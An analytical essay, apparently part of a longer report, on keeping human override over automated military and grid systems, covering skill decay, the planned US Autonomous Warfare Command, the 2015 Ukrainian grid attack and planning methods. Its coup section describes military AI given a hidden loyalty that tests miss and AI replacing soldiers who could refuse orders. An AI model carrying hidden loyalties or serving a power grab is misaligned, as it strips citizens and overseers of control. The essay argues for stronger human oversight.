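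Missing beginners are harder to notice and much harder to replace. Suppose a navy has 100 ship-handlers who each serve for 20 years, so that five retire and five join every year. It then automates steering and stops recruiting ship-handlers. After ten years it still has 50, all with at least ten years' experience, and their average score on a skills test might be higher than before. After 20 years it has none, and if it starts recruiting again, it first has to find someone to teach the beginners. Bainbridge made this point about the second generation, and it is why the Royal Navy's future destroyer captains matter more than its present ones.

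Organisations tend to measure how people use their skills when they should measure learning. Records of AI use show how people apply the skills they already have, but much less about whether they are acquiring new ones, a problem that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the stock–formation gap. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure learning but involve few people, and the records that cover millions do not measure it.

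### What practice can keep

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was too risky. She recognised that simulators can't prepare operators for faults that nobody has foreseen.

Practice works best on the skill that people practise. US rules require airline pilots to make three take-offs and landings every 90 days, which they may do in a simulator. That helps them stay in practice, but Casner and colleagues found the bigger weakness in navigation and in spotting failures, which a few routine landings hardly test. A better schedule would include some sessions in which the pilot loses the map or gets a false reading. After the McCain collision, the NTSB similarly told the Navy to make bridge sailors demonstrate that they could transfer steering and thrust between stations. Electricity companies that keep manual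 operation possible also have to drill their staff in it.

A hospital could switch the software off on certain days and record each doctor's detection rate. This would keep doctors in practice and show early on whether they were getting worse. Some patients might lose the benefit of the AI on those days, which matters if it finds cancers that doctors miss. Judging by the Norwegian figures, the loss would be small for patients of experienced doctors and larger for patients of trainees.

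Practice also takes time, and small crews have little of it. The Navy's plan for the Littoral Combat Ship allowed no time for training at sea, but sailors on the USS Freedom trained for about an hour a day anyway, partly to stay proficient. GAO pointed out that they could have spent that hour resting. If each sailor in a crew of 250 trains for an hour a day, that comes to 1,750 hours a week, or the work of 25 sailors on a 70-hour week. Planners who leave practice out of their staffing model will count those 25 sailors as a saving.

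The working week the Navy adopted in 2019 includes time for individual training. But in 2021, GAO found that the Navy was preparing a new training programme without having worked out how many hours sailors would need to spend on it.

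## The US Autonomous Warfare Command and the people who can refuse an order

On 30 September 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. It was meant to bring together the military's scattered work on drones and other uncrewed systems. He offered young service members a future in robotics, with new careers running these systems. But a navy that wants experienced ship-handlers in twenty years has to convince young sailors now that ship-handling has a future.

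*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to have "service-like authorities". Normally the Army, Navy and other services recruit and train troops and buy equipment, while combatant commands fight with the forces the services provide. A command with service-like authorities does some of both. Special Operations Command has worked this way since the late 1980s.

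Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt quickly, and he wants front-line units to have more say in what the military buys. He gave a temporary team, Project Agincourt, a year to prepare the command. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, runs the team with Max Strasiser, a senior chief in the Navy SEALs. Hegseth made the choice, and no public account describes AI or an optimizer playing any part in it.

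West and Strasiser set out the command's approved mission in a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is to work with industry to build affordable uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, while "winning the cost exchange" (destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons cost the United States). In an October open letter, West and Strasiser promised to judge success by how fast battlefield problems get working solutions, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

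The mission statement therefore lists speed and cost as objectives but not the human ability to override the weapons. The omission proves little, because the statement is only a sentence long and other rules still apply. But an officer who spends three weeks checking that a drone swarm stops on command will look three weeks slower when judged on speed.

### What is decided and what is planned

Most of the command still exists only on paper.

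| Part of the plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mission | Official |
| Project Agincourt | At work, reporting directly to Hegseth |
| Robotics specialists in the Army | First ten graduated in October |
| Robotics careers in every service | Announced, with directions to the services due by 4 December |
| A component command in each service | Announced |
| Talks with Congress about legal powers | Due by 31 December |
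| Commander | Pentagon's choice due to reach the president by 7 January 2027 |
| First working version of the command | Target of 1 October 2027 |

Creating a new combatant command requires a law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a similar command, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, in Section 917 of *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The section would allow the Pentagon to create the command but not require it. It would exclude the commander from nuclear command and control, and bar the commander from directing forces in another command's region unless that region's commander or the defence secretary agrees. On 23 July, senators withdrew a motion to take up the bill (BillTrack50, 2026).

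West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress passes nothing, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could therefore use his existing powers to create a weaker version of the command, even if Congress denied it a legal basis of its own.

He would also need money, and the Pentagon has not published a budget for the command. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds are supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and that the bill's passage is in doubt.

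The nearest available figure is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon office that buys and develops such systems. It began with $225 million. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, more than it requested for the entire Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that more than $53 billion of that also depends on reconciliation. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for the group, which is less than 2 per cent of the request but still about four times its initial funding.

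### How an organisation can outlast its equipment

Even cheap drones can create lock-in, because the people and offices that keep ordering them stay in place much longer than any drone. A warship lasts thirty years, but a small drone may last one flight, and next year's model can be completely different.

Careers are probably the slowest part to change. Under the Senate proposal, each service would create specialist jobs, training courses and promotion tracks for robotics. The Army has already started. *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026) describes ten warrant officers who completed its first course for robotics technicians at Fort Bragg. Someone who enters such a field at 25 may sit on promotion boards at 45 and choose among people who entered the same field. Fighter pilots have headed the US Air Force for most of the past four decades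 without anyone conspiring to put them there.

The Senate text would give the command its own budget category, so each year's request would start from the last one and have a four-star officer to defend it. A company that builds a drone factory to meet those requests then needs more orders, as do the members of Congress who represent its workers. In May, when Hegseth was planning a smaller version of the command, *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, told contractors that the smaller command would create a "durable organizational home" for requirements, doctrine and demand.

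Doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight, can make reliance on uncrewed systems hard to reverse. If every war plan assumes that uncrewed boats will scout ahead, a later leader who wants crews to do it must rewrite the plans, retrain the staff and find the crews.

The Senate proposal would also make the commander the main authority for operational tests of robotic systems, except on programmes that the Pentagon's independent test director oversees. For many of these systems, the officer whose command exists to spread them would then judge whether they work. Even an honest officer might find it hard to fail a system that the command's own staff had asked for.

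Even so, such an organisation need not be permanent. The Pentagon closed Joint Forces Command, another four-star headquarters, in 2011. In *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026), a Senate staff member told DefenseScoop that the services should take over raising uncrewed forces "sometime in the future", but Section 917 sets no date. Replicator, the Pentagon's earlier drone programme, is not a very encouraging precedent either, because when the Pentagon dissolved it in 2025, it turned the remains into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

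One-time money would weaken the effect, since reconciliation could pay for many drones in 2027 and none in 2028. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained about the same practice for missiles and other munitions, writing that "the surest way to demonstrate consistent demand is consistent budgeting".

The Air & Space Forces Association, which lobbies for the Air Force, objects to a separate command. It argues in its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) that the people who develop uncrewed aircraft should work with those who develop crewed ones, so that the two fit together from the start. The Air Force's supporters have a motive to object, because it would lose influence to the new command, but they also have a point, which bears on human control as well as efficiency. If one office is responsible for crewed equipment and another for uncrewed, neither would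 naturally sponsor an optionally crewed design.

### Refusal as a check on leaders

The override capacity described so far belongs to leaders, such as an admiral who wants to recall a ship. People in crewed jobs also have power over the admiral, because they can refuse orders. American service members must obey lawful orders, but the law does not protect a soldier who carries out an obviously criminal one.

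Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) build on this in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. Their argument about the armed forces is roughly as follows.

1. A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to carry out the orders.
2. Those people can refuse, stall, warn others or change sides, and leaders who expect this may not try.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the same work and could be loyal to the leader alone.
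4. The leader could then act without winning anyone over.

The report also describes how the builders of a military AI could give it a hidden loyalty that tests fail to find, and how a few officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover. All these dangers involve systems that could replace soldiers and officials almost completely, which the drones in the 2027 budget cannot do. Force design matters because a government could cut these jobs long before it noticed that it had also lost the people who might refuse an order.

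People who could refuse an order probably decided the outcome of the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991. On the 19th a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, declared a state of emergency. They held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, resisted from the parliament building, with crowds outside. That day Major Sergei Yevdokimov, whose tanks stood nearby, took them over to Yeltsin's side.

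The following night the plotters prepared to storm the building, with the KGB's Alpha group in the lead. Alpha's officers inspected the site and concluded that they could take it, but only by killing many people. They did not go in. The heads of the airborne troops and the air force held back too. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles, and the next day the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city.

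The participants told much of this story afterwards, when it was very useful to have been on Yeltsin's side, and the plotters denied ever giving a final order to attack. Alpha had been willing to use force seven months earlier, when it helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, in an operation that killed fourteen people. The leaders in Moscow then denied responsibility, so Alpha's officers had good reason to fear that they would take the blame again.

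That mixture of motives makes the case more useful, because it means the check does not rely on unusual courage. Some of the men were probably protecting themselves, a motive that a drone lacks because it has no career to lose and cannot be put on trial.

### How far the argument holds

Soldiers often obey, and a single refusal achieves little if the leader has time to find someone else. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian of the Chinese army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced and later imprisoned him, and the army went in under other officers and killed at least hundreds of people.

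An illegal plan is more likely to fail if it needs many people to obey. Suppose it needs twenty units, and each commander has a one-in-ten chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If one program controls all twenty units and has the same one-in-ten chance of refusing, the plan goes ahead 90 per cent of the time. The example overstates the protection human commanders provide, since real commanders copy one another and a careful plotter picks the loyal ones. But it shows why replacing many separate judgements with one is risky, even if the one is no worse than the average soldier's.

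Human armies also carry out coups, as the tanks in Moscow showed. A government with fewer officers has fewer potential plotters, and some civilian leaders might feel safer with machines that cannot mutiny. This is a serious objection to the claim that more soldiers always mean more safety. But plotters and their opponents can both try to recruit soldiers, whereas a force that one small group can command gives an advantage to whoever takes control of it first.

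Uncrewed forces also need many people. The Royal Navy's new squadron has about as many as a frigate. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan* reports that Hegseth, asked whether he would equip service members with AI or replace them with machines, said it had to be both. Technicians can refuse to charge batteries, but a useful refusal, like any other override, requires information and time. A mechanic who services a drone on Monday may not know what it will do on Friday, whereas Alpha's officers could see the building and the crowd.

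People are getting less time to decide whether to refuse an order. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used an AI system to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers could have shared the work, and the rate doesn't measure how carefully any of them checked a target, but few people faced with such a list will have long to consider whether an entry is lawful.

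Perhaps engineers should build the refusal into the software. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Software can be more consistent than a frightened conscript, and it has no family that someone could threaten. Engineers could also test it on thousands of illegal orders before deployment.

It is hard to decide who should write the rules for when software refuses an order, and who should be able to change them. A leader with access to the update system could remove every drone's ability to refuse overnight, but nobody could do that to twenty commanders. A program that refuses too readily is also dangerous, since it might reject a lawful order to stand down. Human and software refusal would probably work best together, with no single person able to disable both.

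Anthropic has already tried a related kind of refusal, seeking to restrict the use of its models with autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes" and cancelled the company's contracts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. That phrase leaves room in principle for software that rejects unlawful orders, but in practice the Pentagon would decide what counted as lawful.

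On 1 May the Pentagon also raised the number of companies allowed to supply advanced models for its most secret networks from one to eight. Davidson and colleagues recommend several independent suppliers, because a hidden loyalty in one company's product would affect only part of the force. Having several suppliers also makes it easier to drop one that refuses, much as the Chinese army dropped Xu.

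The argument from refusal also applies much more to some jobs than to others. An uncrewed missile ship in the mid-Atlantic would be of little use in a coup. The argument is strongest for soldiers, police and guards who might face a crowd in the capital, and for the officers who control their weapons and communications. A planner worried about political control could automate most minehunters and still want people in those jobs.

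### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no leader tries to seize it. Their reason is that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A state needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has reason to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over more of this work, the state can neglect them with less risk to itself. Voting may continue, but citizens have less power to make the state heed their votes.

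The separate losses can reinforce one another, even when each step is sensible for whoever takes it. If companies need fewer workers, governments get a larger share of their tax revenue from companies that use AI and have more reason to listen to those companies. The companies can then use their influence to win rules that favour further automation.

Britain is a rough example. In 1918, after four years of needing millions of people to fight and make weapons, it gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and many women over 30. Campaigners had also demanded the vote for decades, so the war was only one reason.

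Costa Rica is a difficult case for this theory because it abolished its army in 1948 and has remained one of the most stable democracies in Latin America. Britain and the United States ended conscription and kept holding elections. Evidently a state can stop needing most of its citizens as soldiers and still answer to them. But all three countries still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about states losing all these forms of dependence together. No country has yet reached that point, so the theory remains largely untested.

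*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could make automation hard to reverse. Countries and companies hand decisions to AI because those that hold back fall behind. The systems become too complicated for people to follow, and so much comes to depend on them that switching them off would do great damage. A president might keep a working off switch for an automated air-defence network but never dare to use it, because an enemy could attack in the hours before people took over. The president would have more choice if some of those people had kept their skills current.

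This forecast concerns systems much more capable and widespread than a drone fleet. An enemy also matters more to this argument than to the others, because a country that slows down alone may keep its override capacity but lose the war. Some of the remedy would therefore have to come from agreements between rivals.

### What American policy controls

The main Pentagon rule is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and the directive also calls for realistic testing and trained operators. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that "appropriate" has never been clearly defined.

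The *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 set up a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless a law imposes them. It also requires the department to adopt advanced models within 30 days of their release. Since Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not law, the board might be able to relax some of the directive's testing rules, though public descriptions of the board's powers do not settle this.

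President Trump signed the second policy, *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, on 5 June. One of its four pillars is assurance, meaning that AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum repeats the one-month deadline but makes no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. They support faster adoption, but want the department to fund evaluation and training as seriously as it funds adoption.

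Congress may put more of this into law. The Senate committee's text would require autonomous weapons to let people intervene or end an attack, to have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and to give the people in charge enough monitoring data. A separate draft from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would ensure that operators can still deactivate a system that behaves illegally or in unintended ways. Neither text is law yet. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in June that he had come to see the need for legislation after 36 years of wanting Congress to leave the military alone.

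These proposals mainly address access and information, two of the five parts of override capacity, and do so one weapon at a time. Suppose the Navy buys thirty uncrewed ships, and each passes its review because a trained team of four can take it over. Every review can be correct even if the Navy has only three such teams, and no one is required to add up how many teams all thirty ships would need. If an enemy jams all thirty, people can take over only three.

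The House committee's proposal comes closer to covering force design because it applies to AI that influences decisions as well as AI in weapons. But it is limited to decisions about the use of force, such as operational planning and the choice of targets. It apparently would not cover software that helped the Air Force decide which aircraft to own in 2045. The Senate's proposed command would have to report every year on robotics careers, but not on the skills needed to operate crewed systems, which might be declining.

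Congress can write force structure into law. The same Senate bill would require the Air Force to keep at least 1,800 fighter aircraft and 180 MQ-9 drones, minimums that the Air & Space Forces Association welcomed in its letter. But the Air Force could meet these minimums even if it had too few people able to take control of the aircraft.

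## Ukraine's power cut of 2015 and the rules that keep manual operation possible

On 23 December 2015, intruders took remote control of the systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies had enough people to take over manually. They sent crews to the substations to close the switches by hand, and restored supply within hours.

*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official account from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, is based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations because the investigators could not examine the technical evidence themselves. It does not give the length of the blackout. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, reported that one company lost 30 substations for three hours. Archer, a security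 consultancy, put the time to restore power at three to six hours.

All three companies were still running under "constrained operations" when American officials published their account on 25 February 2016, two months after the attack. Switching by hand had restored the electricity but not the damaged control systems, so staff presumably had to keep doing manually some of what the computers had done.

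### Why the crews could do it

A substation contains circuit breakers, large switches that connect power lines or cut them off. Operators normally work them from a distant control room, but a worker at the substation can usually do it from a panel there. If intruders are sending the remote commands, the company can switch the equipment to local control and send a worker to operate it.

Crews sent to substations have to close the breakers in a sensible order, because reconnecting too many customers at once can overload a line and cause a second blackout. They also need to know which breakers are open. If the control room's screens are wrong or blank, a worker can look at the equipment and report by phone. The Ukrainian companies still had the switches, staff and knowledge to do this, and their customers could survive a few hours without power.

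Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on a bill that responded to the attack. The committee thought the attack could well have been worse. Nobody seems to have kept the manual switches as a defence against hackers. The Ukrainian companies had probably just automated less, and no optimizer or AI system had a part in that.

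### What a more automated grid might lack

The committee's comparison is the main evidence that other grids would do worse, but it is weak. In it, the committee names no American utility and doesn't say how many manual controls or field crews any company has removed. American utilities also send out thousands of workers after every big storm, so they still have people who can drive to a substation. But a crew that is good at repairing fallen lines may never have run part of a network without a control room.

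Idaho National Laboratory does much of the US government's research on protecting industrial equipment. In *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, its engineers Lampe and Gold (2025) recommend designing manual modes that need very few people, so that a company can use them in an emergency without its full staff.

Staffing makes a large difference to the length of a blackout. Suppose a company loses 30 substations, and a crew needs 45 minutes to reach each one and reconnect it. Eight crews can finish in three hours. If the company has cut back to two crews, each has 15 substations to visit and the job takes more than 11 hours, even though every switch still works. (The travel times are invented, but the 30 substations are the number in the SANS and E-ISAC report.)

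### Three American-led efforts, none of them binding on companies

Since 2015 the US government and its partners have produced a law, an engineering method and a set of guidelines that deal with manual operation, but none of them requires a power company to keep any manual switches.

| Measure | What it asks for | Who must comply | Cost | Who checks that manual operation works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
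| Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, 2019 | A study of ways to protect critical controls, including non-digital ones | The Department of Energy; companies could volunteer | $11.5 million authorised | Researchers could try methods with volunteers |
| Cyber-informed engineering | Manual modes, written procedures and regular drills | Nobody | No general estimate; each company pays for its own changes | The company itself |
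| Guidance on AI in industrial control, December 2025 | A way back from AI to ordinary automation or manual control | Nobody | No general estimate; each company pays for its own changes | The company itself |

Binding rules for North America's high-voltage network require transmission operators to plan for the loss of a control centre and test the plan every year. But an operator can comply by moving to a backup control centre, which may run the same kind of software. The rules also mostly exclude local distribution companies like the ones attacked in Ukraine.

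### The study of analogue controls

Senators introduced the first version of the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016, less than six months after the attack. It became law in December 2019, as section 5726 of that year's defence act. The final text, reprinted by CustomsMobile, required the Department of Energy to set up a two-year programme in its national laboratories. Researchers would work with companies that volunteered, look for new kinds of weakness, and evaluate ways to isolate the most critical systems. Congress named "analog and nondigital control systems" and physical controls among the options.

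An analogue control works without software. For example, a mechanical relay opens a circuit when the current gets too high, and a hacker cannot reprogram it remotely. Analogue control is related to manual operation but differs from it, because a relay can protect a line with no person involved. If a study had recommended relays everywhere, following it would have made the grid safer without necessarily making people better able to run it.

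The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists the programme's other work: a national engineering strategy, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, model designs for substations and other sites, and 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems. Neither it nor Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* lists a study of analogue or manual backups.

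The law also called for a final report within two years of the first spending. The department's page describes that report as "coming soon". Congress may already have a version, because the law required the report to go to its committees, not to the public. The law exempts information that companies shared under it from public disclosure. This is reasonable, since a list of a grid's weak points would be very useful to an attacker, but it means outsiders cannot find out whether anyone tried running part of an American grid by hand, or how long it took.

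### Designing for the loss of the computer

The Act led to a strategy, published in June 2022, that promotes cyber-informed engineering. Idaho National Laboratory had already done the early work on this approach, in which engineers assume an attacker will get in and design the equipment so that the attacker cannot do much damage.

Lampe and Gold apply the method to automated plants, where a controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target and adjusts a valve or motor. They describe three ways engineers can add physical protection: replacing a digital part with a physical one, backing up the digital part with a physical one, or setting a physical limit that the software cannot exceed. A relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of the computer's commands.

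Motor drives are a smaller example. Many new ones need a software tool to change their settings, so someone who compromises a maintenance contractor might change them too. Lampe and Gold suggest considering a drive with small physical switches on its case. An intruder would then have to enter the building to change the settings, which is possible but much harder for someone abroad.

For manual operation, they recommend controls marked Hand, Off and Auto, with Hand letting a worker run the pump or motor directly. They want companies to write down the procedures for local operation and routinely drill staff in them. They also suggest that engineers plan for "A Day Without Automation" by working out how the plant would cope if it lost the people, materials or equipment its automation depends on.

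Lampe and Gold would rather have a plant run slowly than stop, because a shutdown may be what the attacker wanted. Engineers should therefore decide beforehand how much performance the plant can safely lose, and test those limits. For example, a water company might keep pumping at half its usual rate, with workers reading the gauges. The Ukrainian companies did something like this for at least two months, but they had to work it out after the attack and with damaged equipment.

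It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted any of this. *Engineering a Cyber-Informed Energy Infrastructure* (2024), from the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office (CESER), described the method as an industry-led practice that was beginning to change how people design energy systems. The office pays for the work, so it has a reason to view it favorably. A count of the companies that had held a manual drill in the past year would be better evidence.

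### Guidance on AI from nine agencies

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a dam or a power station. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, a problem already seen among doctors and pilots.

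The agencies advise companies to set thresholds at which a system stops using AI, for instance when its outputs fall below a safety standard. Emergency plans should include ways to bypass or replace the AI, and companies should seek contracts that let the operator turn AI features off. Staff should be trained to check the AI's outputs against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or what they see and hear themselves. The agencies also want companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

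The main gap in the agencies' advice is that it does not require a manual fallback. The agencies ask for a way to return any AI-enabled process to "traditional automation or manual", so a company can comply by switching from AI to an ordinary computer program. This would help if the AI made a mistake, but it would not have helped in Ukraine, where the intruders had taken over the ordinary automation. For the most important equipment, the agencies ought to ask for both fallbacks, at least one of which does not depend on the network.

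The agencies also include an invented example of how a company might decide whether to buy AI. The company wants software that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It will consider the project a success if downtime falls by 25 per cent, maintenance costs fall by 15 per cent and overall equipment effectiveness rises by 10 per cent. None of these targets measures whether the maintenance staff could still spot a failing generator without the software. The software only gives advice, and the listed risk is replacing a part too early. But nine agencies that warn about lost skills left skills out of their own example, so a busy plant manager probably will too.

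All the advice is voluntary. CESER plans to continue cyber-informed engineering between 2026 and 2030, alongside a programme whose work will include protecting AI systems used to operate the grid.

### The case against hand switching

A control room can reconnect a substation in seconds, while a crew may need an hour to get there. Lampe and Gold, who want manual modes, point out that automated systems work faster and more consistently than people and keep workers away from dangerous equipment. A tired worker in the dark can close the wrong breaker and damage a transformer, or send current into a line that a colleague is repairing. Manual panels can also let an intruder who climbs the fence switch off equipment.

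Nor did manual switching deter anyone. Attackers cut off part of Kyiv in December 2016, a year after the first blackout.

Scale is a more serious problem. Patrick Miller of Archer praised the Ukrainian operators but thought a long attack on a larger part of the transmission system could have gone differently. A controller can send a command to 300 substations nearly as easily as to 30, but on the earlier figures a company would need 75 crews to visit 300 in three hours. Modern grids also include millions of solar panels, batteries and car chargers in people's homes, and no company could send a worker to each.

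People would lose fine control over the devices but keep coarse control over the network. A crew can disconnect a whole neighbourhood at the substation, and manufacturers can build home batteries that switch to a safe setting when they lose contact. Somebody still has to design for this, and Lampe and Gold admit that engineered protections are hard to scale because engineers often make them for one particular situation.

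Whether manual operation is worth the money depends heavily on how often companies would need it. Suppose it would shorten a blackout caused by an attack from three days to six hours, and such an attack comes once in thirty years. Each affected customer would be spared 66 hours without power, or an average of 2.2 hours a year. If the same money could buy automation that prevented three hours of ordinary power cuts a year, customers would seem better off with the automation. If attacks come every ten years, manual operation saves 6.6 hours a year, more than twice as much as the automation.

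Nobody knows the right frequency. The average also makes manual operation look worse than it is, because a single 66-hour outage does far more harm than 66 separate one-hour outages. In a long outage, hospitals run out of fuel for their generators and water pumps stop. A company can usually keep its old manual switches when it installs automation. The extra cost is then mostly maintenance and practice, which is probably small for a switch and larger for a crew.

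### What a military could copy

A navy could use most of the engineers' method for its uncrewed ships. It could write down what each ship should do at reduced performance, such as slowing down and locking its weapons, and test those limits before deploying the ship. It could also hold its own day without automation, when a squadron has to recover its ships with the data links off.

It could also borrow from *Cyber Conservative Operations*, a paper that proposes protective steps for companies to plan in advance and take when they expect an attack. A power company with a day's warning could staff its main substations so that nobody has to drive there later. A navy could likewise move its boarding teams closer to its uncrewed ships when a crisis begins, before it loses contact with any of them.

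In other ways, the substation example applies poorly to uncrewed ships. A substation is fixed and can be reached by road, but an uncrewed ship may be a thousand miles away and moving. Electricity workers also get some practice at no extra cost during routine maintenance visits. A boarding team for ships that normally sail without a crew has no such routine work, so the navy would have to pay for all its practice.

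Grid companies mostly prepare for storms and breakdowns, when nobody is trying to slow the repairs. In Ukraine in 2015, however, the attackers damaged equipment that the companies would need for recovery, and the American investigators concluded that the attackers meant to hinder it. Even so, nobody shot at the crews on their way to the substations. Since 2022 Russia has bombed Ukrainian substations and killed people repairing them, and a boarding team in wartime would face that kind of danger from the start.

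An enemy can also exploit the fallback. If a navy sets a threshold at which its ships stop using AI, an opponent who learns the threshold can feed the ships bad data until they reach it. A power company faces this risk from hackers, but a warship would face it from every enemy it fights, so the navy would have to keep its thresholds secret and vary them.

The Ukrainian customers could wait three to six hours for their electricity. A navy could accept a delay like that when bringing a ship home from a distant patrol or making one safe after a ceasefire, but not when a missile is two minutes away. Manual control is therefore most useful for recalling a ship, holding it in place or disarming it. An uncrewed ship could leave missile defence to its computers and still have a hatch, a plug for a portable control unit and a trained team within reach.

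## Making human override part of what the planner optimises

A ship won't have a hatch, a plug for a control unit or a team trained to use them unless somebody asks for them early enough. A planner can make this override capacity a constraint that every design must meet, or score it as an objective alongside cost and firepower. The planner can also leave the search unchanged and let a reviewer reject the result.

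### Constraint, score or veto

Suppose a navy wants to be able to turn a ship round within six hours of losing contact with it. As a constraint, this rule is clear, and it excludes a ship that takes seven hours, however many extra missiles that ship carries. But it also excludes a ship that takes six hours and ten minutes and costs half as much. If planners set the limit before they know what is feasible, they may find that no affordable ship meets it.

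Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, make a similar complaint about constraints on AI. They worked at the AI company DeepMind and wanted to stop programs that learn by trial and error from doing needless damage while pursuing a reward. A robot that may never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. They therefore prefer a penalty that reduces the reward in proportion to the damage. The robot will still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is large, but it will walk round a vase because the detour takes little effort.

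A scored objective works in the same way. The planner might add $5 million to a ship's price for each hour it takes to turn the ship round. The ship that misses the limit by ten minutes now wins easily, but so would a ship that takes 40 hours to turn round, if it were over $170 million cheaper than the six-hour one. A planner who would rather not put a price on each hour can show leaders the trade-off between price and turn-round time on a Pareto front.

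A reviewer can go aboard the finished ship and notice problems that nobody thought to put into a formula. But by then the navy has spent much of the money, and the search discarded the alternatives long ago. Rejecting the ship would leave the navy without one, so the reviewer will be under strong pressure to approve it.

A navy should probably use all three, because they fail in different ways. It could set a modest constraint, such as being able to stop and recall every armed ship without the data link, and give plans a higher score for any control beyond that. It could then hold the review when it has one ship, before it orders the next twenty.

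### What an open choice is worth

A planner needs some idea of the value of override capacity to score it. Economists studying land worked out part of the answer in 1974.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by objecting that studies of pollution treated uncertain outcomes as certain. Anthony Fisher later set out their argument in its simplest form. Someone must choose between developing a piece of land now, which is irreversible, and preserving it and deciding again later, when they will know which use is better. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, himself included, replaced the uncertain future benefits with their average.

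This undervalues preservation, because an owner who has kept the land can wait for the facts and then pick the better use. The two calculations of its future value are:

- deciding now = the larger of (average benefit if preserved) and (average benefit if developed)
- deciding later = the average of (whichever benefit turns out larger)

Deciding later can never have a lower expected value than deciding now. The difference is the option value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, obtained a similar result with the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind taking risks.

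The same reasoning applies to berths. In an invented example, a navy chooses between an uncrewed ship and a ship with spare berths, and scores each by its usefulness minus its cost. Either ship can sail without a crew in the first period. In the second, the navy learns whether it can trust the software that steers the ship.

| Ship | First period | Second period if the software is trustworthy (probability 0.8) | Second period if it is not (0.2) | Expected total |
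|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed | 10 | 10 | −20 | 14 |
| With spare berths | 7 | 10, sailing uncrewed | 2, sailing with a crew | 15.4 |

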